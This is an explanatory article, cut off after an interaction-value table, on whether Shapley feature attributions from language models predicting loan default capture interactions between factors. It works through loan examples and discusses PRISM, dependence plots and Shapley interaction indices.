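# Whether feature attributions from language models capture interactions, and how conditioned Shapley averages can test it

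## Loan predictions, Shapley values and interactions

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction among its inputs. A lender whose model puts a borrower's chance of default at 15% may want to know how much of that figure comes from the size of the loan and how much from the borrower's income. Shapley values are among the most widely used ways to do this. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Machine learning researchers later applied them to models by treating inputs as the players, most often through a method called SHAP.

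Inputs can interact, however. A $30,000 loan may add more risk for a borrower who earns $60,000 than for one who earns $120,000, so the risk it adds depends on income. A Shapley value still gives each input a single number. Researchers disagree about how much of an interaction that number can capture, and the disagreement now extends to language models, which people have begun to ask for predictions of this kind.

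### From a borrower's record to a probability

Lenders keep their data in tables, one row per loan, so each row has to be turned into a prompt, the text sent to a language model. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple one. The prompt asks the model to predict whether a loan will end "Fully Paid" or "Charged Off" (written off as a default). It then lists 21 borrower details, such as loan amount, annual income and interest rate, each on its own line as a name, a colon and a value. The model has to return a probability between 0 and 1 with a brief explanation, in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. The loans come from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender whose public records many credit studies use. The prompt contains no solved examples, so the model relies on its general training.

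That prompt is a request for the probability of repayment. The probability of default is one minus this, and using it instead would only reverse the sign of every attribution on the scale introduced below.

Other papers format the record differently. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) turns rows of US census data into short bulleted sentences. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a method that rebuilds a model's probability from Shapley values. It presents single loan records as JSON and batches of them as a table.

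How the model gives its answer probably matters more than the layout. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Cruz and colleagues used these probabilities by asking a multiple-choice question with answers A and B and dividing the probability of A by the sum of the two. They also tried asking directly for a number between 0 and 1. When GPT-4o mini predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.24 with the multiple-choice question and 0.05 when it was asked for a number. Its ability to rank people by income fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing. In models tuned to follow instructions, the multiple-choice probabilities also tended towards 0 or 1, however uncertain the outcome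 was.

Those were 2024 models, and the ranking of the two routes may not be stable in any case. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which route looks better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are identical. Anyone computing attributions has to pick one route and keep to it, because the "prediction" under study depends on the model, the prompt and how the reply is read.

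The model can also reply with a phrase. Nan and colleagues tried seven phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and converted them to probabilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95. The researcher chooses these values by convention. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models rank such phrases in much the same order as people do but associate them with different probabilities.

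### Factors, main effects and interactions

A *factor* is one input to a prediction, such as loan amount or annual income; much of the literature calls it a feature. An *attribution* is a number measuring how much one factor moved a particular prediction. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) class Shapley values as measures of effect, meaning the direction and size of a change in the prediction. They distinguish these from measures of importance, some of which track how much a factor improves the model's accuracy. They also stress that such methods describe the model and only indirectly the world. If a model exaggerates the risk of large loans, a correct attribution for loan amount will be exaggerated too.

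The attributions discussed here are amounts of *log-odds*. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.182 has log-odds of about −1.5, and 0.818 has about +1.5. Because the scale has no ceiling or floor, contributions can be added on it without the total ever leaving the range of possible probabilities. Logistic regression, long a standard tool of credit scoring, works this way. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, write it for a loan with m factors as

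log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

where each x is the value of a factor and each β a fixed coefficient. The product of the two is that factor's contribution, and the contributions plus the constant β₀ make up the prediction exactly.

Under this equation, an extra $10,000 of loan adds the same log-odds for every borrower. The loan has only a *main effect*, the part of a factor's effect that does not depend on any other factor. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) give the general condition in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. If a factor interacts with no other, the prediction is the sum of a function of that factor alone and a function of all the rest. If the prediction cannot be split this way, there is an *interaction*, the part of a joint effect that remains after subtracting the separate effects. A complete decomposition has a constant, a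 main effect for each factor, and a term for each pair, each triple, and so on up to one term for all the factors together. The remainder depends on the scale, because effects that add up exactly in log-odds generally do not in probabilities.

### The Shapley formula

To find out what a factor contributes, we have to compare predictions with and without it. This requires a *value function*, a rule for what the model predicts when only some factors are known. We write v(S) for the prediction when only the factors in the set S are known. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that every choice of value function yields its own Shapley values, so the phrase "the Shapley value" is incomplete without a named value function.

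One convenient rule uses a *reference instance*, a typical case whose values stand in for the missing factors. Nan and colleagues use a typical borrower who borrows $20,000 over 36 months, earns $60,000, has no past delinquencies, and has similarly ordinary values for the other factors. To get v(S), one gives the model a borrower with the real applicant's values for the factors in S and the typical borrower's values for the rest, then converts the resulting probability to log-odds.

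The Shapley value of factor i, out of m factors in all, is then

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out factor i, including the empty set. Each S is a *background set*: the other factors already known to the model when factor i arrives. The second bracket is the change in the prediction on that arrival. The first bracket is a weight, with |S| standing for the number of factors in S and the exclamation mark for a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

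The weights come from counting the orders in which the factors could be revealed one at a time. Of the m! possible orders, |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! start with the factors in S, in any arrangement, followed by factor i and then the others. Each weight is therefore the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S precede i, and the Shapley value is the average effect of factor i over all orders. Every size of background set gets the same total weight. With twelve factors, for example, the empty set has a weight of 1/12, and the eleven one-factor sets have 1/132 each, which also adds up to 1/12.

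The Shapley values of all the factors add up to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction for the reference instance. In any one order, the successive changes add up to this difference, and averaging over orders preserves the total. Nan and colleagues prove this for models that return a fixed number for a given input. It will hold only approximately for a language model whose reply varies from run to run.

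The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of factors. Twelve factors have 4,096 possible combinations of known and unknown, and 21 have more than two million, so researchers sample instead. AlMarri and colleagues explained 250 loans using four random orders and five stand-in borrowers, which they estimated took roughly 440 model calls per loan. Published Shapley values for language models are therefore estimates, sometimes from few orders.

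### A loan with two factors

With two factors there are only two orders, and everything can be worked out by hand. Let L be the loan amount minus $20,000, in units of $10,000, and let I be the income minus $60,000, in units of $60,000. Suppose a model's predictions follow the equation

log-odds of default = −1.5 + 0.4L − 0.4I − 0.2LI

exactly. The constant corresponds to the probability of 0.182 that Nan and colleagues obtained from a language model for their typical borrower; the other coefficients are invented for ease of arithmetic. Larger loans raise the risk, higher incomes lower it, and the last term makes a large loan less risky for someone with a high income.

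Take a borrower who wants $30,000 and earns $120,000, so that L = 1 and I = 1. The typical borrower, with L = 0 and I = 0, supplies the missing values. The value function has four entries:

| Known factors | Loan amount used | Income used | Log-odds | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20,000 | $60,000 | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Loan only | $30,000 | $60,000 | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| Income only | $20,000 | $120,000 | −1.9 | 13.0% |
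| Both | $30,000 | $120,000 | −1.7 | 15.4% |

If the loan amount comes first, it moves the log-odds from −1.5 to −1.1, a change of 0.4. If it comes after income, it moves them from −1.9 to −1.7, a change of 0.2. The loan amount's Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0.3. Income changes the log-odds by −0.4 when it comes first and by −0.6 (from −1.1 to −1.7) when it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The two values sum to −0.2, as they should, because the prediction moved from −1.5 to −1.7.

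The interaction can be read from the same four numbers. Bordt and von Luxburg give the component belonging to a pair as the value with both factors known, minus the value with each known alone, plus the value with neither: −1.7 + 1.1 + 1.9 − 1.5 = −0.2. This is the coefficient of LI in the equation. The loan's Shapley value of 0.3 is its main effect of 0.4 plus half of −0.2, and the −0.5 for income is −0.4 plus the other half. The reason for the even split is that whichever factor comes second picks up the whole interaction, and each of them comes second in one order out of two. (Interactions among larger groups divide equally too.)

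If the same $30,000 loan goes to someone earning $60,000, income is at its reference value, so I = 0 and the interaction term is zero. The loan contributes 0.4 whether it enters before or after income, so its Shapley value is 0.4 and income's is 0.

This calculation works only if the model's answers are precise enough to show the differences. If the model had to reply with one of the seven phrases above and chose the nearest, all four probabilities in the table would become "unlikely", or 0.2. Every difference would then be zero, as would both Shapley values, even though the equation behind the answers had not changed. Numerical answers can also cluster around a few values. When Nan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini directly for the chance that a hospital patient would be readmitted, it often gave 0.35 or 0.65 for quite different patients.

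### Whether the model interacts and whether the explanation shows it

A model's predictions can contain an interaction that the explanation, meaning the list of attributions given to a lender or an auditor, doesn't reveal. The predictions in the example contain one. But the attributions for the borrower earning $120,000 are just 0.3 and −0.5, and a model with the equation −1.5 + 0.3L − 0.5I, which has no interaction, would produce the same two attributions and the same 15.4%. Nobody could use that borrower's explanation to tell the two models apart.

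Comparing two borrowers with different incomes shows the interaction more clearly than looking at one. In the model without the interaction, a $30,000 loan has a Shapley value of 0.3 at either income, while in the model with it, the value is 0.4 at an income of $60,000 and 0.3 at $120,000. When analysts plot a factor's Shapley values against its level, the points usually form a scattered band instead of a clean line. Bordt and von Luxburg attribute this scatter to interactions, because each value includes a share of the factor's interactions with all the others.

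Even then, the attributions understate how much the loan's effect changes with income. Once the borrower's income is known, the effect of the larger loan falls from 0.4 to 0.2 between the two incomes, but its Shapley value falls only from 0.4 to 0.3. At higher incomes the effect and the Shapley value can have opposite signs. For someone earning $240,000, the equation makes the $30,000 loan less risky than the $20,000 one, by 0.2 in log-odds, yet the loan's Shapley value is still 0.1 because it averages the −0.2 with the 0.4 that the loan would add for a borrower on a typical income. The Shapley value is correct, but a lender who took it to mean that cutting the loan would make this customer safer would be mistaken about the model. Attributions can also differ between groups of borrowers for reasons unrelated to any interaction in the model, so a difference doesn't by itself show an interaction.

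### Computed attributions and stated reasons

The attributions discussed so far are computed from outside the model, by changing its inputs and recording how its answer changes. One can also ask a language model to explain its predictions. This *self-explanation* is itself generated text and may not match how the predictions behave, so AlMarri and colleagues treat it as an unverified claim and check it against computed Shapley values. In their study, the self-explanation from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, was that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, but the model's computed attributions at high ratios pointed in the opposite direction.

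AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*. They asked four small open models whether each factor has a positive, negative or neutral impact, and compared the replies with the correlation between the factor's values and its Shapley values. On loan repayment, the replies matched for between 3 and 8 of the 12 numerical factors, depending on the model and on whether the prompt also requested a rationale. Guessing would match about 4. They suspect that the replies follow the everyday associations of words like "profit" or "liabilities". The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they were asked about each factor in general and shown no particular borrower. It also can't detect interactions. In the worked example, "positive" correctly describes the effect of loan amount at incomes of both $60,000 and $120,000, even though the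 effect is half as large at the higher income.

The evidence that models' stated reasons are faithful is stronger for larger models and richer explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets of mostly medical, business and census records turned into text. Five predictor models had to guess how a tested model would answer a related case, with and without that model's explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The study let related cases differ from the original in two factors at once, because changing one factor at a time can't show whether an explanation captures factors acting together.

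A model's explanation can also be a counterfactual, which names a change to the input that would have altered its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to offer changes that work only trivially, and do poorly when the change has to be small. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are more often right about which edits would change their decisions, but warns against treating the results as direct access to a model's internal reasoning.

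Computed attributions do not show how a model gets from inputs to outputs either. A Shapley value summarises only how outputs respond to inputs under a chosen value function. Its advantage is that anyone with access to the model can repeat the queries and check the sum, whereas a stated reason has to be tested against other evidence.

A language model may also be asked to explain another model's predictions. Geng and colleagues had three commercial language models rank the factors behind the loan-default predictions of a logistic regression and of XGBoost, a method built on decision trees that can pick up interactions. The language models reproduced the ranking almost without error when they were given the computed attributions, but mostly failed to do so without them. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt brought their rankings closer to those of the logistic regression but did not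 consistently help with XGBoost. Geng and colleagues take this as a sign that language models struggle to recover reasoning driven by interactions from the prompt alone.

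## The view that single-factor Shapley values already reflect interactions

One number per factor may capture more than it seems to. In half of the possible orders income comes before the loan amount, so if a high income makes a large loan less risky in the model's predictions, the loan's Shapley value falls. Nan and colleagues make this argument for language models in the paper that introduced PRISM, and they support it with a check on LendingClub loans. (Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use the same name for a different system, which forecasts events from news text.)

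The earlier two-factor loan example supports this view. The Shapley value fell from 0.4 to 0.3 at the higher income, and the attributions still added up to the whole change in log-odds. A single number per factor is enough for someone who wants only the final probability.

### From paired prompts to a probability

Nan and colleagues designed PRISM to make predictions as well as explain them. They argue that a language model's stated probability for a single case is often noisy, but the model is more reliable when it compares two cases. PRISM therefore adds up many small comparisons to get a new probability.

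In one example, PRISM measures how much an age of 79 contributes to a predicted stroke risk. One prompt describes two women with hypertension and a body mass index of 22.3, and gives an age only for the second. The model estimates each woman's probability of a stroke, and PRISM converts the estimates to log-odds and subtracts the first from the second. If the estimates were 0.10 and 0.25, the log-odds would be about −2.2 and −1.1, so age would have added 1.1, given the same sex, hypertension and body mass index.

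Hypertension, sex and body mass index are just one possible background set. To pick another, PRISM shuffles all the factors into a random order and keeps the ones that come before age. After K rounds it takes the mean:

φᵢ ≈ (1/K) × Σ ( f(Sₖ ∪ {i}) − f(Sₖ) )

Here f is the log-odds of the model's answer and Sₖ is the background set in round k. The weights of the Shapley formula no longer appear, because random ordering already produces each background set as often as its weight requires. PRISM repeats this for every factor, adds the results to a starting level φ₀, and converts the total back:

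probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

The starting level can be the log-odds of a stroke in the general population, or simply zero if nobody knows a suitable figure.

Interactions affect the estimate through the variety of background sets, which is why Nan and colleagues recommend drawing several. With few draws, the estimate depends partly on chance. In the two-factor example, the loan adds 0.2 when the model is given the income and 0.4 when it isn't. Ten draws will usually include between three and seven with the income, so the estimate for the same borrower could range from 0.26 to 0.34. Averaging over many borrowers reduces this error.

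PRISM's total need not match the model's direct answer. Each factor gets its own random background sets, so the changes no longer add up exactly along any one order. The model's replies also vary, and *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that Shapley values then lose their guarantees. Nan and colleagues ran their main comparisons at a temperature of 1.0, which allows some randomness in each reply. The two probabilities can differ widely. For one hospital patient, the direct answer was a 0.35 chance of readmission within 30 days, while PRISM gave 0.79, and the patient did return. For a Manchester City home match against Tottenham, which City lost, the direct answer was a 0.65 chance of a City win, while PRISM gave 0.44. PRISM was closer to the outcome in both examples, but they also show that its attributions explain its own probability, which may be quite different from the model's direct answer.

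### Filling the gaps in a table

With one comparison per prompt, a loan with 12 factors and ten background sets per factor would need 120 prompts. For records that fit in a table, Nan and colleagues put all ten pairs for a factor into one prompt. This reduces the number to 12 prompts per loan, although the model still has to evaluate 240 rows.

A model may overestimate someone's risk merely because a detail is "unknown", so the table version fills every blank cell from the reference instance, the typical borrower already described. That person borrows $20,000 over 36 months at 14% interest, earns $60,000, owns a home, has been employed for three years and has a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 680–710. The attribution for a $30,000 loan therefore measures the effect of borrowing $30,000 instead of $20,000. If the applicant and the typical borrower have the same value for a feature,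 the two rows of each pair are identical and that feature's attribution should be zero.

One of the four loans that Nan and colleagues set out in full shows how the attributions add up to a prediction. The borrower wanted $30,000 over 60 months at 19.4% interest and earned $42,000. The interest rate added 0.71 to the log-odds of default, the longer term 0.51, the loan amount 0.48 and the low income 0.46. More than ten years in work lowered them by 0.55. Together with the other factors, the attributions totalled 2.93. Adding this to the starting level of −1.50 gives log-odds of 1.43, or a 0.81 probability of default, and the borrower did default.

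The prompts for tables ask for a risk score from 1 to 10, while the prompt in the stroke example asks for a probability. If dividing the score by ten gives the probability, moving from 3 to 4 adds 0.44 to the log-odds and moving from 2 to 3 adds 0.54. Of the 48 attributions for the published loans, 18 are zero and 24 are between 0.38 and 0.55 in size, which is about what we would expect if the factor moved the score by one point in most comparisons. PRISM reports attributions to two decimal places, but the underlying judgements are much coarser.

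### Predicting loan defaults

Nan and colleagues first tested how well PRISM's probabilities predicted outcomes. For the lending data, they drew 300 loans, half of which had defaulted, and used GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro with ten background sets per factor. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

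| Method | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 0.612 | 0.536 |
| Average of ten direct answers | 0.636 | 0.528 |
| Direct answer with 20 solved examples | 0.591 | 0.626 |
| BIRD | 0.610 | 0.555 |
| PRISM | 0.655 | 0.654 |

PRISM scored highest with both models. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, it led the average of ten direct answers by 0.019, and its score had a standard error of 0.031, so a different sample of 300 loans could easily have changed the order. On a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, the ten direct answers were slightly ahead, at 0.631 against 0.626. The gain with Gemini-2.5-Pro is more convincing, mainly because that model's direct answers were barely better than guessing.

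The comparison with BIRD, a 2024 method, has some bearing on interactions because BIRD assumes that factors are independent, and PRISM ranked borrowers better than BIRD with both models. But BIRD also sorts numbers such as income into a few bands, so its lower score may have nothing to do with interactions. It is also hard to tell why PRISM did better than direct answers. PRISM uses 240 scores per loan and the direct method uses at most ten, so PRISM's results may just be less noisy. A method that ignored interactions could have achieved the same AUROC.

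### Loan amount and income

The evidence about interactions comes from a separate check, also on the lending data, with GPT-4.1-mini. Nan and colleagues sorted loans by loan amount and annual income and averaged the Shapley value of loan amount within each group. They then did the same for the Shapley value of income. Each average is a *conditioned Shapley average*: the mean Shapley value of a factor over cases grouped by that factor's level and another factor's level. A *cell* is one such group, for example loans over $30,000 to people earning over $120,000. They single out these results:

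| Factor averaged | Loan amount | Annual income | Average Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Over $30,000 | Up to $60,000 | Higher than 0.18 |
| Loan amount | Over $30,000 | $60,000–$120,000 | Higher than 0.18 |
| Loan amount | Over $30,000 | Over $120,000 | 0.18 |
| Annual income | Below $10,000 | Over $120,000 | −0.26 |
| Annual income | Over $30,000 | Over $120,000 | −0.65 |

For a borrower who starts at the typical 18.2% risk of default, adding 0.18 to the log-odds raises the risk to 21.0%. Subtracting 0.26 lowers it to 14.6%, and subtracting 0.65 lowers it to 10.4%. So a high income reduced the predicted risk much more with a large loan than with a small one.

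Nan and colleagues conclude that "PRISM can indeed consider feature interactions", both in the Shapley values and in the final estimate. They reason that a factor's Shapley value in PRISM depends on the other factors as well as on the factor itself. They also limit their finding about risk to PRISM, saying that "within PRISM" a loan of over $30,000 counts as less risky for people earning above $120,000 than for people earning less.

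The design has a good deal in its favour. In each comparison the factor being averaged stays in the same band while the other factor changes, so a main effect alone gives the attribution little reason to move. The two sets of averages also agree. Because two factors share their interaction equally, a high income that makes large loans safer should lower the loan's attribution as income rises and make income's attribution more negative as the loan grows. Both happened. If nothing else differed between the two income cells, the change of 0.39 would even be an understatement, because income's Shapley value would show only half of the change in the interaction. (The agreement is weaker support than two separate experiments would be, since both sets of averages come from the same model and the same data.)

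The averages may support this conclusion only weakly. Nan and colleagues do not report error margins for the cells or the number of loans in each, and small loans to people on high incomes may be rare. The change of 0.39 is also smaller than a single point on the 1-to-10 scale, as converted above. Averaging over many loans can reliably detect a shift of that size, but averaging over five or six may not. They did not repeat the check with the second model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds there. More basically, the cells may differ in other respects, and the log-odds scale may itself create differences.

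The individual cases in the paper's appendix give mixed support. In one heart-disease example, the attribution for ST depression, an electrocardiogram reading, changes sign between patients, which Nan and colleagues take as a reflection of interactions. But a main effect would be enough to reverse the sign, because the patients' readings lie on opposite sides of the reference value of 0.8. The attribution was −0.59 for a patient with a reading of 0.0 and 0.44 for one with a reading of 1.5.

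Cases in which the factor's value stays the same are more informative. In the income data, being an executive or manager contributed 0.49 for one person and 0.99 for another. In the lending data, having a mortgage contributed nothing for two borrowers and 0.42 for a third. An interaction would explain both differences, but chance might too, because the estimates used ten random background sets per factor and the model's replies vary.

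Nan and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 14 January 2026. No revised version or published review seems to have appeared since, and no one seems to have repeated the check on newer models. Both models in the lending experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may treat loans and income differently.

### Dependence plots coloured by a second factor

The idea of reading interactions from single-factor attributions is older than PRISM and goes back to the SHAP dependence plot, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced and named. The plot shows a factor's Shapley values against the factor's level, with one dot per person.

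Lundberg and colleagues trained a model made of 7,000 small decision trees to predict the risk of death, using health records from 9,932 Americans followed for up to 20 years in an earlier survey. They then plotted each person's Shapley value for systolic blood pressure against the blood pressure itself. People with the same blood pressure often had different Shapley values, which spread the dots vertically. Colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people. They suggested that high blood pressure is less surprising in old age, and that it may take time to cause fatal complications. To check this reading of the plot, they calculated pairwise interactions separately. The interaction between blood pressure and age accounted for most of the vertical spread, and very little spread remained once they removed all interactions.

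PRISM's check does much the same with numbers. Its averages could be produced from a dependence plot for loan amount, coloured by income, by dividing both variables into bands and averaging the heights of the dots in each combination. A grid of these averages is easier to read than the plot. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) found coloured dependence plots hard to read in an aircraft wing design problem, because the dots were too scattered to show how two variables interacted. However, the grid hides how much the dots within each cell vary.

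A tree model always returns the same output for the same input, and Lundberg and colleagues could compute its Shapley values exactly, without sampling. Vertical spread in their plots therefore has to come from the model. In PRISM, some of the spread comes from the choice of background sets and from variation in the language model's replies.

The approach has a mathematical justification when the Shapley values are exact. In a model without interactions, everyone who borrows $30,000 gets the same attribution for it, whatever their other details. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) presents this result and its converse. If every factor's Shapley value depends only on that factor, the model has no interactions, because the prediction is the sum of those values. So if two borrowers with the same loan amount get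 different exact attributions for it, the model must contain an interaction, though not necessarily one with income.

Günther and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It uses the variance of a factor's Shapley values among cases with the same level of that factor, averaged over the levels. If this average is at most ε for each of d factors, some model without interactions matches the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. Little scatter in all the plots therefore limits how much interaction there can be, but only loosely. With 12 factors and a typical scatter of 0.05 in each, ε is 0.0025 and the bound is 0.36, which allows a typical error of 0.6 in log-odds.

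The same paper warns against using these plots to predict what would happen if one person's factor changed. In a model of heart disease, Günther and colleagues took one patient and the 50 most similar ones, and found that the Shapley value of age rose with age. But when they increased only that patient's age in the model, the predicted risk fell. The plot shows only the Shapley value of age, and changing someone's age can also change the Shapley values of other factors, such as whether exercise brings on chest pain. The difference between the conditioned averages of two loan bands could mislead a lender in the same way.

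*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by the researchers who introduced dependence plots, repeated the blood-pressure analysis on 14,407 people and found the same result for age. It also found a similar spread in a model of kidney disease, which seemed to come partly from differences in blood urea nitrogen, a measure of waste in the blood. The paper says that interactions can appear in the pattern formed by many explanations, but that the single-factor values in each explanation mix them with main effects.

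## The view that interactions need terms of their own

Interactions between factors change their Shapley values, and comparing many borrowers can show this. The objection is that giving each factor a single number combines its interactions with its main effect, and nobody can recover the two parts from the total. The argument relies on a mathematical result that shows exactly what goes into each Shapley value.

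### Splitting a prediction into components

Bordt and von Luxburg proved in 2023 that any prediction function is a sum of components, one for each group of factors:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ + Σ fᵢⱼ + Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + f₁₂…ₘ

The sums run over single factors, pairs, triples and so on, and each component depends only on the values of the factors in its group. The value function determines what the components are. For a group S,

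f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L)

where L runs over every subset of S, including S itself and the empty set. For a pair, this is the four-term calculation from the two-factor loan example. For a triple, it is the value with all three factors known, minus the three values with two known, plus the three with one known, minus the value with none. The alternating signs remove whatever the smaller groups already account for.

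The theorem requires that the value function v equal the model's actual prediction when every factor is known, and that v(S) depend only on the borrower's values for the factors in S. Filling in the factors outside S with values from a reference instance meets both requirements.

Adding the length of the loan to the running example gives it a group of three. Let T be 0 for the typical 36 months and 1 for 60 months, and suppose that

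log-odds of default = −1.5 + 0.4L − 0.4I + 0.5T − 0.2LI + 0.12LIT

The last term means a high income offsets less of the risk of a large loan when the loan runs longer. For someone who earns $120,000 and wants $30,000 over 60 months, L, I and T are all 1, so the components equal the coefficients.

A Shapley value adds up the components that contain the factor, each divided by the size of its group:

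φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + (1/m) f₁₂…ₘ

This extends the even split between two factors. The last member of a group to arrive gets the whole component, and each of the k members arrives last in 1/k of the orders. The Shapley value is therefore 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.34 for the loan amount, −0.4 − 0.1 + 0.04 = −0.46 for income, and 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54 for the loan term. They sum to 0.42, the difference from the typical borrower's log-odds of −1.5 to this borrower's −1.08.

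Researchers in several fields have arrived at the same rule. Bordt and von Luxburg trace it to a 1997 game theory paper. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) derives it from a condition on the components, without Shapley's axioms or any orderings. In climate science, a method for dividing a modelled change among its causes shares interactions equally, and *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that this method also gives the Shapley value. The dispute is therefore about whether the resulting total is useful to report, not about the arithmetic.

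Giving interactions their own terms does not avoid the choice of value function, because the components depend on it just as Shapley values do. Bordt and von Luxburg show that each way of splitting a function into components corresponds to one value function. In the two-factor example, if the typical borrower earned $120,000 instead of $60,000, an applicant on $120,000 would have no interaction between loan and income, because their income would match the reference. The loan amount's main effect would be 0.2 instead of 0.4. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the rule used here the single-reference value, and they say the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

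### What the total conceals

Models with and without an interaction can produce the same Shapley values, as in the two-factor example. Suppose one model adds 0.3 to the log-odds for a large loan and 0.3 for a long term, while a second adds 0.6 only when the loan is both large and long. For a borrower with a large, long loan, both models give attributions of 0.3 for the amount and 0.3 for the term. But if that borrower cuts the loan to the typical amount, the log-odds fall by 0.3 in the first model and by 0.6 in the second. The attributions are correct for both models, but the borrower can't use them to work out how much a smaller loan would lower the risk.

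A factor can also score zero while it takes part in several interactions. In a model where loan amount has no main effect, a large loan might add 0.4 to the log-odds if the borrower rents and subtract 0.4 if the borrower has worked for more than ten years. For a renter with a long work history, the loan's Shapley value includes half of each interaction, so it is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. A lender might conclude that the model ignores loan size, even though the same loan adds 0.4 for a renter who has just started work.

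Main effects and interactions can cancel in the same way. Hiabu and colleagues use the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both factors have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.3. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ contributes 0.4 and its share of the interaction contributes −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. Yet raising x₁ by one unit would lower this person's prediction by 0.4. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that there are functions in which a relevant factor has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one does not.

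Similar confusion occurs outside constructed cases, in models trained on real data. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) examines a model that predicts whether hospital patients with Covid-19 will survive. For one 55-year-old, hypertension had a Shapley value of +7.1 percentage points, as if it improved the patient's chances, although it lowered the chance of survival across the whole dataset. The patient was much younger than average, and the model treated hypertension as less dangerous at that age, so the Shapley value combined a harmful main effect with a favourable interaction between hypertension and age.

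One answer is to use coloured dependence plots, which the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) still describes as a way to see interactions. Hiabu and colleagues object that the plot doesn't correct the misleading number an individual receives. They also object that SHAP values depend partly on how the model treats unrealistic combinations of inputs, so two models that agree on every realistic case can have different plots. The first objection matters most for explanations addressed to one person, such as a refused applicant. It matters less for the check on LendingClub loans, which aimed to learn about the model from averages.

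### An index for pairs

To give a pair of factors a score of its own, we can compare one factor's effect when the other is known with its effect when the other is not. For a background set S that contains neither i nor j, this is the second difference:

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S + i + j) − v(S + i) − v(S + j) + v(S)

If the two factors don't interact, it is zero for every S. The *Shapley interaction index* is its weighted average over all background sets:

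Iᵢⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (m − |S| − 2)! / (m − 1)! ) × Δᵢⱼ(S)

The weights come from treating the pair as one player, shuffling it among the other factors and noting which of them come before it.

In the two-factor loan example, the only background set is the empty one, and its weight is 1. The index is therefore the −0.2 already calculated as the pair's component. Including the loan term gives two background sets, each with a weight of ½. The second difference is still −0.2 when the term is unknown, and is −1.08 + 0.6 + 1.4 − 1.0 = −0.08 when the term is known to be 60 months. The index is the average of the two, −0.14.

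That average is the pair's own −0.2 plus half of the three-way 0.12, so it is not itself a component of the model. The index mixes the effects of larger groups into pairs, just as the Shapley value mixes the effects of pairs into single factors.

Lundberg and colleagues turned the index into *SHAP interaction values*, the method behind their separate check of the blood-pressure plots. They give half of each pair's index to each of the two factors and define a factor's main effect as whatever remains of its Shapley value. For the two-factor loan, the result is a small table whose rows add up to the ordinary Shapley values:

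| | With loan amount | With income | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 0.4 (main effect) | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Income | −0.1 | −0.4 (main effect) | −0.5 |

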